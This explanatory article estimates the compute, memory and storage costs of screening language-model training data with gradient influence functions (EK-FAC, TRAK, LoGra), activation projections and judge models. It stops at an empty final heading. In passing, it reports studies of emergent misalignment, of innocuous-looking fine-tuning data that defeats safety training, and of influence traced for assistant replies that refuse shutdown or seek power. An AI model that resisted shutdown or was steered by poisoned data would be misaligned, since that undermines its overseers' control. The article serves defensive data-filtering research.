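# What it costs to screen training data with gradients, activations and judge models

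## Screening training data and counting what it costs

Training-data screening scores every example in a language model's training set for how likely it is to cause behaviour the developer does not want. A language model is a network of numerical weights, called parameters, that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. The trained model's behaviour depends on the examples it trained on, so a developer whose model gives dangerous advice or flatters its users may want to rank those examples by how likely they are to have contributed to the problem, and remove the worst before training again.

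The amount of data to rank depends heavily on the stage of training. A pretraining corpus is the mostly ordinary text from which a model learns language and general knowledge. For today's leading models, it runs to tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A fine-tuning set is a much smaller collection, usually of prompts paired with good answers, that developers use afterwards to shape how the model behaves. It may hold anywhere from a few thousand examples to about a million; Tulu 3, a popular public set, has 939,343.

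Searching for bad-looking text often fails to catch harmful training data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from two earlier findings that show why. Betley and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples (6,000 pieces of insecure code) makes it give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. He and colleagues (2024) used gradients to pick 100 harmless-looking examples, many of them lists and maths questions, which a toxicity filter would probably have missed. After they fine-tuned a model on these examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

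### Three families of screen

Influence functions are the best-known way to score examples by gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast some quantity changes as each weight moves. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour f as

influence(z) ≈ − ∇f(θ)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

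where θ stands for the trained weights. The quantity f, the query, is a number that measures the behaviour. In their case it is the log-probability of a particular completion, for instance a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. Its gradient ∇f is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that reply more likely as fast as possible. At the other end, ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. Training moves the weights against this gradient, hence the minus sign.

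The middle factor is the inverse curvature. The matrix G measures how sharply the training loss curves along each direction in weight space. Its inverse shrinks movement along sharply curved directions, where a small step would worsen the model's other predictions, and enlarges it along flat ones. The small constant λ keeps the inversion stable. If the whole product is large and positive, adding another copy of z to the training set should make the behaviour more likely.

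The curvature matrix G has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so it is too large to store for a large model, and Grosse and colleagues use a compact approximation called EK-FAC. To reduce computation, they multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature once per query, then take the inner product of the result with each training gradient. This avoids repeating the inversion for every training example. The resulting score is still an estimate, valid only near the trained weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions match the effect of actual retraining poorly in neural networks. Some screens omit the curvature. Reddy and colleagues rank examples by gradient similarity alone, arguing that removing the worst fifth of a dataset requires only a ranking.

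Activation screens use a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a text, rather than its weights. Researchers can often find a direction among these activations that goes with a trait such as malice or sycophancy. An example's score is the inner product of its activations with that direction. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also test the projection difference, a refinement that subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt. An example that only repeats what the model already does then scores near zero, but the model has to generate an answer to every prompt first. They show that the projection difference roughly equals an influence function with the direction as its query if one replaces the curvature and some further terms with identity matrices, so it is a cruder estimate of the same quantity.

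The third option is to have a language model, called a judge, rate each training example against a rubric, which is a written description of the unwanted behaviour. Reddy and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge as a baseline, scoring each document from 0 to 5 for safety. The rating is based only on the text, so it can be reused whichever model will train on the example, but it can also miss the harmless-looking examples above.

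A developer can reduce the compute needed for scoring through distillation, by computing the score for a sample, training a small model to predict it, and running that model over the full dataset. A small model trained on a judge's ratings is a distilled classifier. Distillation also works for influence scores, and *Influcoder* (2026) treats it as a separate family of methods, alongside those that use gradients or representations of the text.

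### The cost of one token

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication by weight matrices. A dense model uses all its weights on every token. It performs two operations per weight, multiplying the weight by one number and adding the product to a running sum, so a forward pass (reading the text) through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

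Computing gradients also takes a backward pass, from the last layer to the first. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the amount of compute this takes. At each weight matrix, the backward pass does two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. The first gives the gradient with respect to the matrix's inputs, which is used to continue the pass to the layer below. The second gives the gradient with respect to the weights. Together they add 4N FLOPs per token to the forward pass's 2N, for a total of 6N.

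Some methods skip the second multiplication. One is LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. Thinking Machines calculate that LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning, or about 4N. A screen that needs only activation gradients also takes about 4N. This includes methods that shorten the activations and their gradients by random projection before combining them, since they never compute the full-size weight gradient.

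Stopping the backward pass early also saves compute. Reddy and colleagues ran it through only the last four blocks of layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and scored all of Tulu 3 in an hour and a minute on eight H100 GPUs. In a test on maths data, four blocks kept most of the detection quality (an AUC of 0.684, where 0.5 is chance), while two blocks did noticeably worse at 0.65. They report a "91.53% speedup". Their method projects before combining, so even with a full backward pass it needs only about 4N of compute, and half of that is the forward pass, which still runs in full. Saved arithmetic alone therefore can't quite double the speed, so it can't explain the figure if it means 91.53% less time. If the figure instead means a rate 1.9 times as high, it is just under the limit, and the shorter pass may have helped reach it by freeing memory for larger batches.

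Activation screens need no backward pass. If the direction is at layer l of L, the forward pass can stop there, which takes about 2N × l/L FLOPs per token. The projection difference takes more compute because the model has to generate answers.

The compute a judge model needs depends on its own parameter count, J, not on the size of the model under investigation. The judge uses about 2J operations for every token it reads, including those in the rubric. A 1,000-token rubric therefore triples the compute needed to read a 500-token example, unless the developer puts the rubric first and keeps the judge's intermediate results for it in memory between examples. Each token the judge writes also takes about 2J operations, but writing is slower than reading because the judge produces tokens one at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching data.

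These rules leave out attention, the operation in which tokens draw on one another. The compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention to all other work as T/(8D) for a text of T tokens and a model of width D. For a model of width 4,096, attention adds under 2% at 500 tokens, but it exceeds all other work beyond about 32,000 tokens.

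The second correction is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. For these models, N in the FLOP count is the number of active parameters, the ones each token passes through. The whole model still has to fit in memory, as does any record of curvature or gradients that covers all the experts.

### The cost of a whole corpus

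Training a model with N parameters for one epoch, or one pass through a corpus of D tokens, takes about 6ND FLOP. Computing the gradient of every example takes the same amount, so a full gradient screen of a pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as an epoch of pretraining. A forward pass over the corpus takes a third of that. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, note that an epoch of pretraining often costs more than a million dollars. Grosse and colleagues call the search "as expensive as pretraining" and point out that a naive search must be repeated in full for every query.

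Tokens are therefore only part of the bill. The total has four parts:

total = set-up + tokens × cost per token + queries × cost per query + storage

Set-up is the work a developer does before scoring any data. Influence functions require fitting the curvature, which takes a lot of compute but happens once per model. An activation screen requires finding the direction, and a judge requires writing and testing the rubric. Distillation also requires labelling a sample and training the small model. Published speeds can exclude set-up. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, reports throughput in queries per second and excludes the time for the training runs under study and for loading the model and data.

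Whether a screen is worth reusing depends on how much work each new query adds. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the corpus can serve many queries if the developer either holds all the query gradients in memory during the pass or writes shortened training gradients to disk as a gradient index. With an index, a later query needs only its own gradient and a search. Activation screens can test many directions in one pass with almost no extra compute, but a direction added later requires another pass unless the activations were saved. A judge model has to be rerun on the whole corpus for each new rubric.

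The query term can also raise the compute of a method that seems to need little. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) computes its gradients up front, then needs two forward passes for every pair of query and training example. The paper describes this second phase as taking orders of magnitude less compute than methods that compute per-example gradients. That is hard to reconcile with a FLOP count, because two forward passes take 4N FLOPs per token and answer one query, while a gradient takes 6N and can serve hundreds of queries.

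### A worked example

We assume a model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of one billion tokens, split into two million examples of 500 tokens each. The running time is the number of FLOP divided by the speed the hardware actually reaches, as in the training rule from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. An Nvidia A100 GPU has a rated peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and we assume it reaches 40% of that, or about 125 trillion.

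| Screen | FLOP per token | FLOP in total | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of every example | 6N | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 107 |
| Activation gradients only | 4N | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 71 |
| Projection at the last layer | 2N | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 36 |
| Projection at the middle layer | N | 0.8 × 10¹⁹ | 18 |
| 8B judge, 1,000-token rubric read each time | 6J | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 107 |
| 8B judge, rubric kept in memory | 2J | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 36 |

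The judge rows exclude the compute for generating the judge's output, which is small if the judge returns a single digit. Even with so little output, a judge as large as the model can use as much compute as full gradients if the rubric is long and the examples are short.

Choe and colleagues measured a case of exactly this size, so their results provide a check on the table. Their method projects gradients without assembling them, so the 4N row applies. It processed 4,696 tokens per second on one A100, or 59 hours for the billion tokens, compared with 71 in the table. For 256 queries with EK-FAC, which in their setup had to recompute every training gradient for each batch of four queries, they estimate 11,300 A100-hours. The FLOP count gives 64 passes of 107 hours, or about 6,800 hours. This estimate is about 40% too low but has the right order of magnitude, and nearly all of it comes from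 the query term.

Their index of projected gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. They quote cloud prices of roughly $4 an hour for an A100 and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage. At those prices, the 59 hours of compute cost about $240 and storage costs about $77 a month, so the total storage bill exceeds the compute bill after a little over three months.

In the table, gradients take two to three times as much compute as a projection at the last layer, and at most six times as much if the projection stops halfway through the model. But measured gaps are often ten times or more. Kowal and colleagues found a gap of about 20 times for the plain projection and 8 times for the projection difference.

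Part of the explanation is that FLOP counts assume the chip is equally busy in every row. The full gradient of a single example from an 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so only a few fit in memory at once, and GPUs work inefficiently on small batches. The FLOP ratio can also change. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the backward pass usually takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, and three times as many when batches are small. The 6N figure also leaves out fitting the curvature and multiplying by its inverse. For a set of only 1,000 examples, fitting the curvature can easily take more compute than scoring the examples.

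## EK-FAC influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues framed the later debate over the cost of gradient screens. In August 2023 they ran influence functions on four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest model anyone had applied the method to was an image model with 300 million parameters. The work is now dated, and the leading models were far larger even then. But *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which edits influential examples, both compute their scores with its curvature approximation, EK-FAC.

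Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language summary of the work, says influence functions had been limited to small models because they require multiplying by the inverse curvature and computing the gradient of every candidate training example. Grosse and colleagues deal with these two problems separately. They fit EK-FAC once per model and use it to multiply each query gradient by the inverse curvature, a step called preconditioning. The candidates' gradients still have to be computed.

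### Fitting the curvature

A weight matrix with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights, so the part of the curvature matrix that covers those weights has (MP)² entries. With M = 4,096 and P = 16,384, that means 67 million weights and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, which take up nine petabytes as 16-bit numbers.

EK-FAC first ignores all interactions between different weight matrices, which leaves one block of curvature for each. It then uses the fact that the gradient at a single token is the outer product of two short vectors: the activations a that enter the layer (M numbers) and the gradient g with respect to the layer's outputs (P numbers). If a and g are statistically independent, the block splits into two factors:

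G ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of a aᵀ and S = average of g gᵀ

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. In the example, A has 17 million entries and S has 268 million, so both fit in memory. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so it's enough to invert A and S. Preconditioning a query gradient V, written as a P × M matrix, then means computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The steps so far are K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

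The "E" in EK-FAC stands for "eigenvalue-corrected". An eigenvector of the curvature matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along it. In K-FAC, each eigenvalue is the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of S. The block has only MP eigenvalues, one per weight, which is few enough to measure individually, so EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with the mean squared size of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvector.

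The correction matters for language models because the gradient of a sequence is a sum over its tokens. The curvature estimate would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, T, if their contributions were independent, and in proportion to T² if they were identical. For the 512-token sequences in these experiments, the two cases differ by a factor of 512, and different directions probably fall at different points between them. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure the eigenvalues on complete sequences. This removes the bias from the eigenvalues but not from the eigenvectors. Damping then only requires adding a constant, λ, to each eigenvalue. They set λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

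A developer can't reuse the gradients from training or scoring for this fit. The backward passes have to use next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, because the actual next tokens in the text give a less suitable matrix. The fit also takes two rounds of passes, one for A and S and another for the eigenvalues.

It also takes a lot of memory. The eigenvectors of A and S fill M² + P² numbers and the eigenvalues another MP. Relative to the layer's own MP parameters, the overhead is

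(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

A transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately, typically widen the activations by a factor of four. With P = 4M, the overhead is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25 times the layer's parameter count. The matrix that narrows the activations again has the same overhead. Grosse and colleagues cover only the MLP weights, which make up most of the model, knowing this misses any influence that runs through attention. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split A and S into two blocks each. This halves the storage for eigenvectors and reduces the overhead to about 3.1 times the parameter count, with a slight loss of accuracy in a test on their smallest model.

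### From the inverse to the gradients

Earlier work mostly used an iterative solver called LiSSA, which often needs thousands of steps and must be rerun for every query. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. Once a developer has fitted EK-FAC, preconditioning a query takes four matrix multiplications per layer. For the example layer, that is about 82,000 FLOP per weight. A gradient takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, so preconditioning uses about as much arithmetic as the gradients of 27 training sequences.

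Searching a pretraining corpus requires computing gradients for millions of candidate sequences, so these gradients now take nearly all the compute. Grosse and colleagues call them "by far the main computational bottleneck" in most of their experiments.

When there are few candidates, fitting EK-FAC can take longer than scoring them. *Usable XAI* (2024) reports that fitting on 500 samples can take hours, while scoring 500 training samples against one query takes about three minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight A100s.

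A naive search of the whole corpus would have cost millions of dollars per query at 2023 pretraining prices, so Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the cost.

### Filtering by shared words

The first method was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that scored highest against each query on TF-IDF. This old technique from document search gives each token a weight that rises with its rarity in the corpus. In the variant the researchers used, a sequence's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query.

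This makes the search cheap. Ten thousand sequences of 512 tokens contain 5.1 million tokens. Computing their gradients on a 52-billion-parameter model would take under four GPU-hours, or about $14, at the A100 speed and price assumed earlier.

But the filter limits what the search can find. When two queries return different influential sequences, the difference may come from the influence scores or only from the word matching. Worse, the filter excludes sequences that are related to the query in meaning but share few of its words, and these matter more as models grow. For a query in which the assistant refused to be shut down, the top 20 sequences on the 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of tokens with the query, while the top sequences on the 52-billion-parameter model shared few. The first sequence on the larger model was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer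 pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

Similarly, English sequences that were influential for the English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A filter on shared tokens would discard most of these sequences for the translated queries. It would probably also discard the lists and maths questions that He and colleagues found could undo a model's safety training, since they share little vocabulary with a harmful answer.

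### Sharing one pass among many queries

The second remedy uses one unfiltered search for many queries, which requires holding all the query gradients in memory at once. Saving the full training gradients to disk doesn't help, because reading them back takes longer than recomputing them.

Full query gradients are as large as the weights they cover, so only a handful fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues compress them. Before preconditioning, a query's gradient for one weight matrix has a rank no higher than the number of tokens in the query, so it can be written exactly as the product of two thin matrices. Preconditioning removes this property, but they found on the 52-billion-parameter model that a rank-32 approximation of the preconditioned gradient changes the final scores by a negligible amount. For the example layer, rank 32 takes 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, about a hundredth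 of the space, so hundreds of queries fit in memory together.

Each extra query adds about 0.3% to the compute for the example layer if the developer multiplies the thin matrices directly with each token's activations and output gradients. A hundred queries would add about a third, which is far less than the compute for a hundred separate passes.

How much compute this saves depends on how many queries you have. In the comparison by Choe and colleagues, the EK-FAC baseline handled four queries per pass, so much of its compute went to passes that low-rank storage might have avoided.

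### How much they searched

Even with batching, Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. To decide how much to scan, they estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would need to find ten with scores as high as the ten best from the TF-IDF filter. They fitted a power law to the highest scores in a scan of about five million sequences and extrapolated. For most queries the estimate was about five million, 500 times as many as the filter kept. They then scanned at least ten million for the remaining experiments.

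Ten million sequences contain 5.1 billion tokens. By the same FLOP count as before, one pass with the 52-billion-parameter model takes about 3,550 A100-hours, or $14,000. The actual cost was probably higher, since this estimate leaves out the EK-FAC fit and assumes high GPU utilization.

The scan was enough to show what kind of text influenced a behaviour. For the shutdown reply, it was largely science fiction about lifelike AIs. For two replies in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, it was almost entirely articles about the dangers of powerful AI. But a full screen has to score every example, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens is about 2,000 times larger than this scan.

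The scores also suggest that deleting a few sequences would have little effect on a reply. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Across the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but 1% of a pretraining corpus is still a huge amount of text.

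### How accurate the scores are

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of against retraining. To compute the PBRF, one continues training from the trained weights with one example upweighted, while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's outputs on other data. This measures a local response, which is what influence functions approximate in neural networks.

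They compared scores for 500 training examples at a time, on small regression and image networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC's scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's in every task, and EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over several queries, even counting the time to fit it. Both correlated better than the plain inner product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. They didn't repeat the test on the three larger models.

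The curvature also made a visible difference to the results. In a search of 100,000 sequences for those that most influenced a sentence about measuring inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained a relevant keyword, compared with 10 of the top 50 ranked by plain inner product. Keywords are a crude test, and the search used the smallest model, but the gap is a reason for caution about screens that skip the curvature to save money.

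Even when influence scores agree with the PBRF, removing the top-scoring data may not have the predicted effect. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Bergson*, a paper describing an open-source attribution library. They retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 400 times and checked how well each method's scores predicted the outcomes. EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.257, compared with 0.983 for MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the entire training run. A ranking with a correlation as low as EK-FAC's can still place harmful examples towards the top, but it will leave many of them further down.

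*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC performed poorly on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with 400 candidates, and that repeating the computation with the same settings sometimes gave different scores. The paper suggests the small model and the small candidate set as possible reasons.

### Screening for one behaviour

Much of the later engineering helps people who run many queries, such as a company that wants to trace any output back to its sources on demand. A developer who wants to remove the training examples that cause one behaviour needs only one query, even if a hundred sample replies define that behaviour. Influence is linear in the query gradient, so the developer can average the replies' gradients first and get the same result as scoring each reply separately and averaging the scores.

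Such a screen needs the curvature fit and one gradient pass over the data, which a few behaviours can share, but no stored index. Quirke and colleagues include a mode that scores each training example against queries chosen in advance and keeps only the scores. This mode needs almost no storage and avoids the loss of accuracy from shortening the gradients.

The query can also be a behaviour with no fixed wording. Quirke and colleagues describe a method in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a judge model rates how strongly each shows the behaviour, and the ratings weight the replies' gradients. They report that Jaburi and colleagues (2025) traced emergent misalignment this way. Filtering the data by the resulting scores reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

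In their 2023 work, Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models, but the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant based on a larger model. This is an important limit, because the scores help explain how a model learned to produce a reply but reveal little about why the fine-tuned assistant gave it. They expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyse, because the final weights then depend heavily on the optimiser and on what the model learned in pretraining.

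*Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions on pretraining data, warns that a training example may score highly because it shares a feature with the query that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. For instance, if the query is an AI's refusal to be shut down, a passage may score highly because it is also about AI and in the first person, even if it contains no refusal. A developer could write a second reply that keeps the topic but drops the refusal, then subtract its gradient from the query's before the pass. This would add almost nothing to the cost.

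## TRAK and LoGra: projected gradients for one billion tokens

When new queries keep arriving, a developer must either repeat the gradient pass or store the training gradients. Full gradients are too large to store. For an 8-billion-parameter model, two million of them would fill 32 petabytes. Random projection shortens each gradient enough to make an index practical.

### Attribution as vector search

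Let R be a random matrix with k rows and one column per weight. Multiplying a gradient by R gives k numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), a k proportional to log(n)/ε² is enough to keep every pairwise distance among n gradients within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. The required k depends on the number of examples and the tolerated error, but not on the number of weights.

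With projected gradients, the influence function becomes

influence(z) ≈ − (R∇f)ᵀ · (RGRᵀ + λI)⁻¹ · (R∇L(z))

The projected curvature RGRᵀ has k rows and k columns. For k = 4,000, it is a matrix of 16 million numbers, which a computer can invert directly. A gradient index stores the last factor for each training example. Each query then takes one gradient, one projection and one multiplication by the inverse curvature, followed by an inner product with every stored vector. This last step is an ordinary vector search, which existing database software does efficiently.

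### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built an attribution method on this idea and tested it on image classifiers and small language models. TRAK treats the model as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. Training a classifier then looks like logistic regression with the gradients as inputs, and statisticians have long had a formula for how leaving out one example changes a logistic regression. After projection and some simplification, the score of training example i for a query z is

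score(i) = φ(z)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ is a projected gradient of the model's log-odds for the correct answer, Φ is the matrix of the training examples' projected gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example i. The formula has the same form as an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ as the curvature. The last factor shrinks the scores of examples that the model answers correctly with high confidence.

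To test such scores, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which later work on attribution often reports. It measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, for instance 100 subsets that each contain half the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each of those outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
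4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs, then average it over many queries.

An LDS of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its predictions are no better than chance. The LDS treats the effects of examples as additive, so it can't show whether a method finds examples that matter only in combination. It also covers all the training data, while a screen depends mostly on the highest-ranked examples.

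Datamodels, the most accurate earlier method, fits its scores directly to the results of retraining. This required training up to 300,000 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. On average, TRAK reached a similar LDS with less than a hundredth of the compute.

But TRAK also averages its results over M models, each trained on a random part of the data, so its running time is M × (training time + gradient time). Park and colleagues used ten models to trace facts in a 300-million-parameter language model. Nobody would train a large language model ten times to screen its data. Park and colleagues suggest averaging over several checkpoints from one training run instead, but a developer who has only the final weights can't do this.

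### Dense projection at 8 billion parameters

TRAK computes the full gradient of an example and then projects it by multiplying it by R. The projection takes 2k FLOP per weight, or 8,192 for k = 4,096, regardless of the example's length. Computing the gradient takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token, or 3,072 for a 512-token example, so the projection takes almost three times as much compute as the gradient at that length. The projection takes more compute than the gradient for any example under about 1,400 tokens, which includes most fine-tuning examples.

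R is also enormous. Choe and colleagues calculate that it would take 128 terabytes for 8 billion weights and k = 4,000, at four bytes per entry. Park and colleagues had already faced this problem at a smaller scale, where 300 million weights and 1,024 dimensions require more than a terabyte. They wrote a GPU program that generates the random entries as needed instead of storing them, and it was over 200 times faster than building the matrix in blocks.

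TRAK has to regenerate 32 trillion random numbers for every batch of gradients, instead of storing them in 128 terabytes of memory. Large batches would spread this work over more examples, but each full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Choe and colleagues report that TRAK ran out of memory on billion-parameter models even on 80-gigabyte A100s. They blame the projection matrix, but with Park and colleagues' program, the full gradients seem at least as likely a cause.

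More structured random matrices can remove most of the arithmetic. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) describes one for which the number of operations grows with p log p for p weights, compared with kp for a dense matrix that projects to k dimensions. This method still needs the full gradient as input.

### Projecting before multiplying

LoGra, the method Choe and colleagues developed, never forms the full gradient. It relies on the structure that makes EK-FAC possible. For one weight matrix, the gradient of a sequence is a sum over its tokens:

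∇W = Σₜ aₜ ⊗ gₜ

where aₜ and gₜ are the same activations and output gradients that EK-FAC uses, taken at token t. LoGra gives the projection matrix the same structure, R = B ⊗ C, with a small matrix B for the activations and another, C, for the output gradients. A Kronecker product of matrices acts on each factor separately, so

R∇W = Σₜ (B ⊗ C)(aₜ ⊗ gₜ) = Σₜ (Baₜ) ⊗ (Cgₜ)

At each token, LoGra projects aₜ and gₜ down to 64 numbers each and takes their outer product, which has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The sum of these outer products over the tokens is exactly the result of applying R to the full gradient.

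For the example layer from the EK-FAC calculation, with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, B and C together have 1.3 million entries. A dense R that also produced 4,096 numbers would have 275 billion entries. Choe and colleagues estimate that LoGra's projection matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model take up about one gigabyte.

LoGra also reduces the arithmetic. In the example layer, projecting a and g and combining them takes about 0.04 FLOP per weight per token, and LoGra skips the multiplication that forms the weight gradient, which would take another 2. Its total is just over 4 FLOP per weight per token, compared with 22 for a full gradient followed by a dense projection of a 512-token sequence.

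Choe and colleagues implement this with small add-on layers, much like LoRA's. Each add-on has a 64 × 64 matrix of zeros between B and the transpose of C. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged, but the gradient with respect to the middle matrix is exactly the projected gradient. Standard training software can therefore compute it with little new code.

Because the projected gradients are so short, LoGra can measure the curvature of each projected layer directly, without assuming that activations and output gradients are independent. *Under the Influence* instead applies K-FAC to shortened gradients. In its tests, the eigenvalue correction didn't clearly improve attribution, so developers using projected gradients may be able to skip the extra pass that the correction requires.

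B and C can be random, or they can select the directions with the largest curvature. Choe and colleagues use damping to justify the second option. Adding λ to the curvature multiplies the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), so directions with small eigenvalues contribute little, and dropping them should do little harm. The high-curvature projection did better on two image tasks but relatively poorly on their one language task, so they used random matrices for the large models. The damping argument gives less support for random matrices, since they don't favour the high-curvature directions.

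### One billion tokens on one A100

The main experiment used Llama3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and a random billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC, the only other method they could run on models of this size. They measured two phases, logging and scoring, on one A100. Logging is the single pass that fits the curvature and, for LoGra, saves the projected gradients. Scoring compares training sequences with queries and is counted in sequence-query pairs.

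| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Logging speed, tokens per second | 1,740 for the factors, then 419 for the eigenvalues | 4,696 |
| Storage after logging | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Queries per batch | 4 | 256 |
| Scoring speed, pairs per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |

EK-FAC is slow at scoring because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries, while LoGra mostly just reads its projected gradients from disk. EK-FAC's batches are small because the model and the full-size gradients take up most of the memory.

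### The 6,500-fold speed-up

Choe and colleagues claim up to 6,500 times higher throughput and five times less GPU memory, and they repeat both figures in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025. Both figures cover only scoring, not logging. The throughput figure is the ratio of the scoring speeds, 79,004 / 12.2 ≈ 6,480. At its fastest logging speed, LoGra used 79 gigabytes, almost all of the card's memory, but it used only 23 gigabytes when it processed one sequence at a time.

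Much of the ratio comes from the difference in batch size. With four queries at a time, LoGra scored about 1,600 pairs per second, or 131 times as many as EK-FAC. The remaining factor of 49 comes from raising the batch to 256 queries. LoGra spends most of the scoring phase reading the index, so comparing each loaded vector with more queries takes little extra time.

Choe and colleagues don't publish totals that combine logging and scoring. The totals below are independent arithmetic from their measured speeds, starting from their estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 A100-hours for 256 queries:

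- **Number of pairs:** 11,300 hours × 3,600 seconds × 12.2 pairs per second ≈ 496 million. Divided by 256 queries, that is 1.94 million training sequences of about 515 tokens each.
- **LoGra logging:** 1 billion tokens / 4,696 per second ≈ 59.2 hours.
- **LoGra scoring:** 496 million pairs / 79,004 per second ≈ 1.7 hours.
- **Gain for 256 queries:** 11,300 / (59.2 + 1.7) ≈ 186.

The 11,300 hours appear to leave out fitting EK-FAC. Fitting it on all one billion tokens at the measured speeds would add 823 hours and raise LoGra's speedup to about 199 times. A developer could instead estimate the curvature from a 1% sample in about eight hours. Either way, LoGra is about 190 times faster for 256 queries.

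The gain is much smaller for a developer who wants to screen for one behaviour. EK-FAC's 256 queries took 64 passes of four queries each, so each pass took 11,300 / 64 ≈ 177 hours. One pass is enough for a single behaviour. LoGra still has to log the whole corpus and read the index once, which takes about 60.5 hours, so it is only about three times faster. At $4 an hour, it would save less than $500 on a billion tokens. Fitting EK-FAC on the entire corpus would raise the gain to about 16-fold, but there is little reason to do that for one screen.

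Most of this threefold gain comes from avoiding full gradients. One EK-FAC pass processes about 1,570 tokens per second. LoGra processes 3,430 with one sequence at a time and 4,696 in batches of 16.

A better baseline would also narrow the gap when there are many queries. If EK-FAC stored its queries in the low-rank form that Grosse and colleagues use, all 256 might share a single pass. Each query would add about 0.3% to the compute, so that pass would take a little over 300 hours, and LoGra would be about five times faster.

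The gradient pass is also the slowest part of LoGra. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse projection, which ignores most of the entries a dense projection would multiply. Their compression step ran up to 165% faster than LoGra's, but logging as a whole was only about 17% faster because the forward and backward passes take most of the time. *Under the Influence* also used shortened gradients, on models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but scored only a sample of five million sentences because scoring everything would have taken too much compute.

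### Accuracy after projection

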